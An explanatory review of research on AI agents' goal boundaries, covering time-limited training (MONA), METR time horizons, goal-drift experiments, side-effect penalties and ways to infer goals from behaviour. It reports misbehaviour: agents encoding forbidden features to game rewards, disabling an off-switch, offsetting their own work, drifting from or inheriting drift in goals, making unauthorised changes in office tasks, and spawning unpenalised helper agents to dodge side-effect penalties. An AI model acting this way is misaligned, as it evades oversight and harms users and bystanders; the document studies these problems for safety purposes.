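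A time limit failed in the loan task when the overseer's forecast was replaced with the actual outcome of letting a frozen copy of a model finish the job. The agent was still optimising a single step, but it went back to encoding nationality. A discount factor of 0 excludes later events only if the reward for the present step does not depend on them.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has limits. It doesn't stop one-step cheating, including misleading the overseer. It removes one incentive for long schemes, but the model may still have others. A system trained with MONA would also probably never have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that human experts did not understand at the time. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

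### Patience and preference look alike

Inferring a time limit from behaviour is harder than setting one. Suppose an agent can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. We see it wait when the delay is 10 steps and take the small reward when the delay is 20, but we don't know how much either reward is worth to it. The table shows the discounted value of the larger reward, with the small reward set to 1. The agent should wait when that value is above 1.

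| Larger reward | Discount factor | Value at 10 steps | Value at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.94 |

The behaviour rules out the top row but fits the other two. One describes an impatient agent that strongly prefers the larger reward, and the other describes a patient agent that barely prefers it. Their effective horizons differ by a factor of ten. Finding the exact delay at which the agent switches its choice would narrow the possibilities, but any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 would still fit with some reward.

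Extra information can resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. They showed that one can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for recovering the reward from two agents with the same environment and reward but different discount factors.

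These results help an observer who knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats them as unknown. In a toy problem where only two agents were observed, every combination of discount factors had some reward function that reproduced both agents' behaviour. About 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. When all the problem's agents were observed, only the true discount factors fitted. For a single deployed agent, the practical lesson is to vary the delays and the setting, and to distrust any horizon inferred from one pattern of choices.

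### METR's time horizon

The best-known "time horizon" in AI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how far into the future its goals reach. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives software tasks to human experts and to models. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the experts took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

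METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon isn't a goal's time limit either. A model with a 12-hour horizon may be working on a goal that ends in a minute, or keeping a website up all year. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split up.

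METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few tasks were left that could show where it would start to fail. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Estimates for models behind the frontier look steadier. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the old intervals.

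METR published its newest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

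How far the chart applies to ordinary work is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart misleads, because OpenAI's data on its own internal research show task lengths growing far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. His data come from only a couple of companies, but METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

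### Whether a goal lasts

An agent that can finish a long task may still stray from its goal along the way. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift* and measure it in a simulated investment fund. A model managed the portfolio and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while news items and e-mails from stakeholders pushed it toward the other goal. The drift score compares its investments with those in a run without this pressure. If the model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

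When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced it. In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its original goal almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Models failed more often by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying new ones.

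The models seem to have drifted because they imitated what they found in their own records, not because time passed. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with gibberish, drift rose with the number of bad examples. However, most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation were not statistically significant.

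In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably in 30 steps of pressure. They then let each model take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting, even though the instruction to maximise profit was still in the prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

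Of the experiments here, this one is closest to the case of a morning instance reading notes from the night before. It suggests that a successor can pick up its predecessor's conduct as well as the written goal, and that it sometimes follows the conduct over the goal. The effect may be weaker in practice, because a page of notes contains far fewer examples to imitate than a full transcript. A pilot version in a simulated emergency room also indicated that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

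Models could also hold on to a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting switched to lowering emissions.

Some of the apparent drift may come from models pursuing a narrower goal than the experimenters intended. In the runs where the aim changed partway, several models put all their new money into the right stocks but left their old holdings alone. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt was unclear about whether the budget included stocks it already held, but not when the prompt was explicit. An agent that takes its goal to cover only new money has kept to that goal throughout, and the goal is limited in which assets it covers.

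## How much of the world a goal covers

An investment goal that covers only new money limits which facts about the world count, and a limit in space works the same way. Suppose we describe the world with a list of variables, such as the temperature of each room, the charge in each battery and the number of bearings on each shelf. A utility function assigns a number to every combination of their values. The spatial part of the goal boundary is the smallest set of variables that determines utility, meaning that any two outcomes that agree on those variables have the same utility. The locations of those variables form a region on a map.

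If an agent has to keep one server room at 20 °C, the set contains only that room's temperature. If it has to keep the room cooler than any other server room in the company, the set contains the temperatures of all the company's server rooms, even though the instruction names only one. The list must not record the same fact twice. If it had separate entries for the temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, the set could include either one, so there would be no single smallest set.

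### A local goal with distant effects

An agent with a goal this small can still have a good reason to act far away. Say its utility is 1 if the server room stays at 20 °C all year and 0 if it does not, so that its expected utility is just the probability of success. The agent can make a power cut less likely to stop the cooling:

| Power supply | Chance of failure in a year | Expected loss at £2 million per failure |
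|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 2% | £40,000 |
| Grid and a generator in the car park | 0.1% | £2,000 |
| Both, plus reserved output from a dam 300 km away | 0.01% | £200 |

The dam adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, but the utility function has no penalty for using it, so the agent reserves the output. If a town near the dam then has blackouts in a dry summer, the agent's utility does not change. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent whose objective concerns one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage".

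Making the agent pay for what it uses helps to some extent. Suppose its utility also falls with each pound it spends, and a failure counts the same as spending £2 million. A generator at £10,000 a year cuts expected losses by £38,000, so the agent buys it. Reserving the dam's output at £5,000 a year cuts them by only £1,800, so it doesn't. But prices restrain the agent only where they reflect the harm. If it could halve the remaining 0.1% risk by reserving all the diesel in the district for £500, it would do so, because that would cut expected losses by £1,000, even if the hospital next door needed the diesel.

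In their scheme for classifying agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's causal impact separately from the complexity of its goals. They grade causal impact by how much the agent can change its environment and by whether that environment is simulated, physical, or reached only through human intermediaries. They also note that the same model can have very different impact depending on the tools it gets. Taking away the server-room agent's purchasing account would greatly reduce its impact without changing its goal.

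### When twice as much is twice as good

Goals also differ in how value grows with quantity. An agent is *scope-sensitive* if it treats twice as much of something as twice as good. More precisely, since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, the agent is indifferent between getting some amount for sure and an even chance of getting double that amount or nothing.

Suppose an agent's utility depends on n, the number of server rooms it keeps cool, and it has three options: 10 rooms for sure, a 90% chance of 100 rooms, or a 10% chance of 1,000 rooms. If a gamble fails, it keeps no rooms cool. The table gives the expected utility of each option under three utility functions.

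| Utility function | 10 for sure | 90% chance of 100 | 10% chance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: n | 10 | 90 | **100** |
| Saturating: n/(n + 10) | 0.50 | **0.82** | 0.10 |
| Capped: n/10 up to 10 rooms, then 1 | **1** | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Each agent picks a different option. The linear agent takes the long shot, because 1,000 rooms are worth 100 times as much to it as 10. The saturating agent always gains something from extra rooms, but its total utility never reaches 1, so it accepts a small risk for a large gain and refuses the long shot. The capped agent gains nothing from an eleventh room. The saturating and capped functions are *bounded*, meaning that no outcome has a utility above some fixed number.

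One proposal in AI safety is never to deploy an advanced agent with scope-sensitive goals, whether as ends or as means. An agent that wants as much profit as possible can always use more resources, so it has a reason to take them from others. An agent that wants a cure for one disease has much less to gain from taking over. Supporters also want to avoid a future in which a powerful agent pursues one set of values, even a well-meant one, without limit and crowds out all others.

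It is hard to say which goals the rule would forbid. "Find a cure for cancer" seems safe, but "find the cure with the highest possible success rate" may not be. A request to earn exactly 10¹⁰⁰ dollars has a cap, but one too high to make any practical difference. People could also get around the rule by asking one agent to write a plan for maximising profit to a file and another to carry out whatever plan the file contains. Agents without the restriction may also earn more or grow faster, so supporters have to hope that the restricted ones would come first and be strong enough to keep the others in check.

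A more basic limitation is that bounding an agent's utility limits how much it can gain from having more of something, but leaves the incentive to be more certain of getting it. The server-room agent's utility is never above 1, yet it still sought the dam. The proposal does cover means as well as ends, so it would forbid collecting power supplies without limit. But designers would then need some way to limit an agent's means, which a bounded utility function doesn't provide.

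### Penalising side effects

A more direct approach is to charge the agent for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state the designers compare against, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how heavily this distance counts. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. An agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it gets no reward otherwise.

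The agent's behaviour depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline solves that problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. Agents rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, since it would have broken had they done nothing. A *stepwise* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Agents with this baseline avoided both kinds of behaviour in these tests.

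For the distance, Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, the average loss in how easily the agent can get to each possible state:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 otherwise. A room with 25 positions for the agent and two vases, each intact or broken, has 100 states. Breaking one vase puts 50 states permanently out of reach, so d = 0.5, and breaking both gives 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so once one vase is broken, the agent has no reason to spare the other.

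*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designers pick some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and charge the agent for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus this penalty, which is scaled to the agent's situation and multiplied by a weight. The idea is that an action that ruins many arbitrary goals probably also ruins the ones people care about.

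The penalty also counts *increases* in ability. In one grid puzzle, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled an off-switch. An agent penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, since staying on didn't reduce its abilities. The full version left the switch alone and passed the four other tests, which included not bumping into a person and not pushing a crate into a corner. The relative reachability agent failed the switch test and the vase-on-a-belt test. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to its baseline and one-sided penalty, and expect it to pass if both are fixed. In a separate experiment, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. Penalizing increases should also discourage the server-room agent from reserving the dam, because a large power supply would help it with many other goals.

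These puzzles have a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. An agent with the attainable-utility penalty and a single auxiliary goal caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as an ordinary agent, depending on the task. It earned less reward than the ordinary agent on one of the four tasks and about as much or more on the others. A crude penalty for every changed cell prevented more side effects on two tasks where little changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward. With a large enough weight on the attainable-utility penalty, the agent stopped moving.

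The stepwise baseline has its own flaw, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, illustrate with an agent that goes out to a shop. It opens the front door, and unless it closes the door again, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Their alternative rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, apart from those that would have become harder anyway. They prove that in a deterministic environment this gives the agent no reason to interfere with others. But its baseline is doing nothing from the very start, which can bring back offsetting.

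Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing that by continuing to reward the agent while its task remains complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, as when the agent is driving on a motorway. Similarly, if an agent that cools a server room does nothing, the room overheats and the machines fail, so the agent would be penalized for preventing this. Many real environments are also chaotic, so almost any action changes a great deal. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent then does nothing at all, and if the weight is low, the penalty no longer prevents real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent foresees more of the differences its actions make.

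*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight after each outcome.

Designers can also list what an agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. Each task has goal conditions and a separate list of permitted changes, and a program checks both. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it also cancels the series, it has met the goal but made a change that wasn't permitted. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

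Much of that total comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal still made an unauthorised change. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm these changes would do. Someone also has to write a list of this kind for each task, which is the work that general penalties were supposed to avoid.

### Saying which room

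So far the goal has concerned "the server room". Which part of the world that means depends on the agent's model of the world, because the utility function takes its inputs from that model, and the model can change. Lindner and colleagues observe that an advanced system may predict better if it changes the features it uses to represent its surroundings, and that its designers would then lose control over how fine-grained those features are.

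Suppose the agent's first model stores one temperature for server room 12. Later it learns a better model, with a temperature for every point in the room: 17 °C near the floor, 20 °C at head height and 23 °C under the ceiling. Its goal mentions a variable that the new model doesn't contain, so the goal has to be translated into the new model's terms. The goal is met if "the temperature of room 12" is translated as the average, but not if it is translated as the temperature at every point. As long as the air was well mixed, both translations gave the same answer, so we can't tell from the agent's past behaviour which one is right.

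Changes to the building cause similar trouble. The company might move the machines to another town and turn room 12 into a canteen. The goal could then concern the place, the machines, or the number that sensor 12 reports, although these were equivalent when the designers wrote it. Map coordinates would tie the goal to the place, but the designers presumably cared about the machines. If the goal is the sensor's reading, a small cooler blowing on the sensor would achieve it while the rest of the room overheated.

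### "My server" and "server 12"

Some goals depend on who holds them. For example, two exact copies of an agent might be running on servers 12 and 13 when there is only enough power for one server. The table gives each copy's utility for each outcome.

| Outcome | Copy on 12, told to protect "my server" | Copy on 13, told to protect "my server" | Either copy, told to protect server 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
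| Only server 12 stays on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only server 13 stays on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose copies of an AI system run on different servers and there isn't enough power for all of them. If each copy is told to protect "my server", the copies have different goals and compete for the power, even though their code and instructions are identical. If they are all told to protect server 12, they have the same goal, and the copy on server 13 has a reason to let its own machine lose power. They may still act differently if they see different information. Whether sharing a goal makes them one agent is a separate question.

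The word "my" therefore turns an instruction into a rule that gives each copy its own utility function. "Here", "now" and "my reward" work the same way. The goal boundary also moves with the agent. If an operator moves the first copy to server 14, "my server" then means server 14, while a goal that names server 12 still covers server 12. If an agent starts a copy on another machine to help it and passes on "protect my server" word for word, the copy will have the goal of protecting the machine it runs on instead. To get help with the original server, the agent has to give that server's number in the instruction.

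Side-effect penalties can refer to the agent in this way too. Attainable utility preservation measures what *this* agent could achieve, and relative reachability measures which states *this* agent could reach. The server-room agent might start a second agent that reserves the dam's output and takes no further orders. The town near the dam would still have blackouts, but the first agent would receive little or no penalty because its own ability to pursue other goals would hardly change.

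## Inferring goals and their limits from behaviour

We can find out whether an agent is protecting "my server" or server 12 by reading its instructions. When nobody has the instructions, or training has produced a goal that nobody wrote down, the main evidence is the system's behaviour. Dennett's standard for ascribing a goal to a system was that doing so should improve our predictions. Several researchers have turned that standard into calculations and experiments.

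### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a recorded sequence of a system's observations and actions. A *device* responds to each situation as if it looked up the action in a table. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best available action toward it. The observer gives each explanation a prior probability of ½, calculates how likely the recorded actions were under each, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

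The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A device responds only to what is directly in front of it and to the direction of its last move, which gives 24 possible situations. The observer starts with no idea what a device does in any of them.

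Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, each of which is the only best move toward the red balloon and a wrong move for the other three. Averaged over all possible error rates, an agent seeking the red balloon would do this with probability 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the agent explanation gives the record a probability of about 1/44. Under the device explanation, the probability depends on how varied the steps were:

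- If all ten steps were in one situation, such as moving right through empty squares, it is 1/286. The system is then an agent with probability 87%.
- If the steps covered five situations, with the same move both times in each, it is 1/100,000. The system is then an agent with probability 99.96%.

So a goal is a much better explanation than a table of reactions when one goal accounts for behaviour in many different situations.

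Orseau and colleagues calculated how likely the triangle was to be an agent rather than a device. The probability that it was an agent was below one in 100 million when it ran in circles for 25 steps, but about 899 in 900 when it went straight to a balloon. Their method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When a triangle set off for one balloon and then turned toward another, the method classified it as a device until they allowed its goal to change occasionally.

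A system that moved randomly came out as 92% likely to be a device, although neither explanation predicted its movement well. The calculation only compares the two explanations, so one can get a high probability without being a good explanation.

The result also depends on how much the observer can compute. With unlimited computation, one can describe any agent as a device by adding a program of fixed length that works out the best action each time, so the agent explanation can have only a limited advantage. Orseau and colleagues discuss a prior that penalises descriptions for the time they take to run, which weakens this effect, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

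### Changing what actions do

A record of behaviour can make an accident look like a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe can stop the water as well as anything that wanted to stop it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue that we also need to know what the system would do in other circumstances. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

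Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the opposite way 25% of the time. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- running right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- running left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

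The experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had a chance to learn this. This swaps the two probabilities, so a mouse that wants cheese should start running left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way 75% of the time.

To apply the method, an experimenter lists the variables and the rule that governs each one. In the mouse example, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter then changes the rules one at a time and records which other rules change in response. An algorithm uses these results to work out which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve, and produces a diagram of the agents and their goals. The method requires that the system can find out about each change, because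 a mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved will keep running right even if it wants the cheese.

A thermostat wired to an air conditioner fails this test, but Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the wiring. They also count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

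Language-model agents are harder to classify. A model's weights are usually fixed after training, but a tester can say in the prompt that the "restart" command now shuts the server down and see whether the model picks another command. If it does, the model together with its prompt has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

### Scoring a goal in bits

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, and the answer depends on which variables the experimenter labels as rules. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show that the algorithm finds no agent in the mouse example if the experimenter describes the same situation without those labels. They propose a score instead, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

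The inputs are the system's choices, a model or simulator of its environment, and a candidate utility function. For each level of success that a system could achieve by that utility function, one constructs the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this policy picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the option)

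where β is 0 for random choice and grows as the system gets better at picking the best option. One then finds the β that best predicts the actual choices. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gave to the choices, minus the same quantity for pure guessing.

Take a system with two options that picks the one its supposed goal favours 90% of the time. The best-fitting policy also picks that option with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the calculation is:

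- prediction using the goal: 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469
- guessing: log₂ 0.5 = −1
- score: −0.469 − (−1) = 0.53 bits

A system that picks the favoured one of two options 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always picks it scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. The score adds up over decisions, so a system that picks the favoured option in 90% of a hundred independent choices scores 53 bits. A system that reliably finds the best of 1,000 options scores about 10 bits on one choice, because it is very unlikely to do that by luck.

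A system that picks the favoured option only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because it avoids the goal as predictably as the other system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score in such cases.

They also prove that the score is always 0 for outcomes the system cannot affect. A purchasing agent might care about the stock at a sister plant that it cannot supply, but its score for that stock would still be 0. The method can therefore find a goal boundary only among outcomes the system can affect.

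Calculating the score also requires more than a log of past behaviour, because one has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. This may be impractical in complicated settings. The score can also change sharply with the situations the system encounters. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different places and get very different scores.

### Estimating a goal boundary

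One could estimate how far into the future a goal reaches by comparing such scores for utility functions that cover longer and longer periods. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent that runs a website makes 100 decisions about maintenance. Each time, it can take the site down for 5 hours of maintenance now or skip it and have a 10-hour outage later. The outage would come after 3, 20, 60 or 200 days, with 25 decisions for each delay. The agent does the maintenance 90% of the time when the outage is 3 or 20 days away, but 10% of the time when it is 60 or 200 days away.

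Each candidate utility function counts the hours that the site is up between the decision and some time limit.

| Time limit | Choices that fit | Score per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 week | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 1 month | 90% | **0.53 bits** |
| 3 months | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 1 year | 50% | 0 bits |

The one-month limit predicts best, which suggests that the goal boundary is between 20 and 60 days. If the test had included only the outages after 3 and 20 days, the limits of one month, three months and one year would all have scored 0.53 bits. When longer limits stop improving the score, the reason may therefore be that the goal extends no further or that the test includes no later outages.

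Discounting could also produce these choices. An agent that halves the weight of an outage for every 30 days of delay would do the maintenance when the outage is 20 days away and skip it when the outage is 60 days away. To distinguish discounting from a strict one-month limit, the tester could make the later outage last 100 hours. The discounting agent would then do the maintenance, while an agent with the strict limit would still skip it.

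The same approach works for space. For the agent that reserved a dam's output to cool a server room, one candidate utility function could cover only the room and another could also cover the town near the dam. Choices between options that keep the room equally cool, but differ in whether the town has a blackout, would help distinguish the two. If the agent reliably picks the option that avoids the blackout, the wider utility function will predict its behaviour better.

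However, a step towards a goal can look like the goal itself. According to a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues, if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the best score for goals about the earlier outcome is at least as high as the best score for goals about the later one. Suppose the agent can influence next month's uptime only by patching the server tonight. Then the hypothesis that it wants a patched server tonight predicts its behaviour at least as well as the hypothesis that it wants the site up next month. The table avoids this problem by considering only utility functions that count uptime. A tester could also adapt an idea from Kenton and colleagues and break the link between tonight's patch and next month's uptime, for example by telling the agent that the server will be replaced tomorrow, and then check whether the agent still patches it.

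An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how an estimate of a goal's reach could come out too small. Agents crossed a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region of one to four squares. The true goal scored 37.8 natural-log units when the region was one square, 16.8 when it was three and 18.9 when it was four. Larger regions are easier to reach by accident, so reaching one is weaker evidence of a goal. But when a program searched for the goal that fitted best, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares fitted better than the true one. Blocking the nearest squares would show whether an agent also cared about the others.

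### How hard language models try

For language models, the best-developed measurements start from a goal that the tester has stated and ask how fully a model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define the score as

(actual result − result of random choice) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − result of random choice)

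Suppose random choice produces towers of 15 cm on average, and a model that could reach 18 cm by using all its skill actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on simulated blocks, with 30 runs of each task for each of three, four and five blocks. To estimate what a model *could* do, they tested the component skills separately and simulated the combined result. There were four main tasks:

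- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements with random errors of about 10%. The model could measure as often as it liked.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known heights into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the same division and build it, while 20% of actions went wrong at random and 20% of status messages came with an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt.
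- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

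The score measured how well a model did relative to its separate skills, rather than plain success. No model carried out the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as those skills allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was its only task, but it did no better than the others on the whole task, so it scored lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it up to its full ability.

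Long prompts were not the main cause of the shortfall. Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models managed the whole task themselves. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait of each model, although every test involved blocks.

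A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and it may stop measuring to pursue that goal instead. The eight models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies.

Newer work examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same and with goals that were steps toward another goal. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did goal-like cues unrelated to the task. The study also used *probes*, which try to read information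 from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

### Many goals, one record

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. This is an old objection in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, reply that such a description makes no false predictions but is uninformative. They call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs under at least two settings of the rules around it. The score from MacDermott and colleagues also handles this case, because the most random policy under a constant utility function chooses actions uniformly at random, which gives a score of 0.

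One can also cheat in the opposite direction by choosing a utility function that rewards exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about outcomes rather than goals about the system's own actions. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would not be very informative.

Many goals remain even after excluding those that are empty or made to fit the behaviour. A mouse that runs right may want the cheese and believe it is on the right, or it may want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left. As Levine explains, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world, so nobody can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

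If we know the goal, however, we can often work out the beliefs. Levine's example is an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments, where the better choice depends on a hidden condition. Say treatment B cures 60% of patients regardless of the condition, and treatment A can cure only patients who have it. The experimenter varies the probability that the condition is present and finds that the agent switches from B to A at 75%. The agent is therefore acting as if A cures 80% of patients with the condition, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

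We can also infer the limits of an agent's goals from what it fails to do, if we can establish what it believes. If a website agent doesn't renew a security certificate that expires on 4 January, a tester should make sure it knows the expiry date before concluding that it doesn't care about what happens in January.

### Who chooses the frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a reference frame, and their argument covers more than where to draw a system's boundary. Whether an action originates inside a system depends on which causal variables the observer uses, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own test depends on this choice. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat adapts if switching the boiler on counts, but not if only a change to its switching rule counts. Even Dennett's reason for dismissing a rock's "goal" of rolling downhill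 is a principle the observer has to adopt.

A system may get a misleadingly low score for goal-directedness if it cares about a variable that the tester left out, so MacDermott and colleagues don't treat a low score as evidence that the system has no goal. The score can also change depending on whether the tester records temperature as "warm or cold" or in tenths of a degree.

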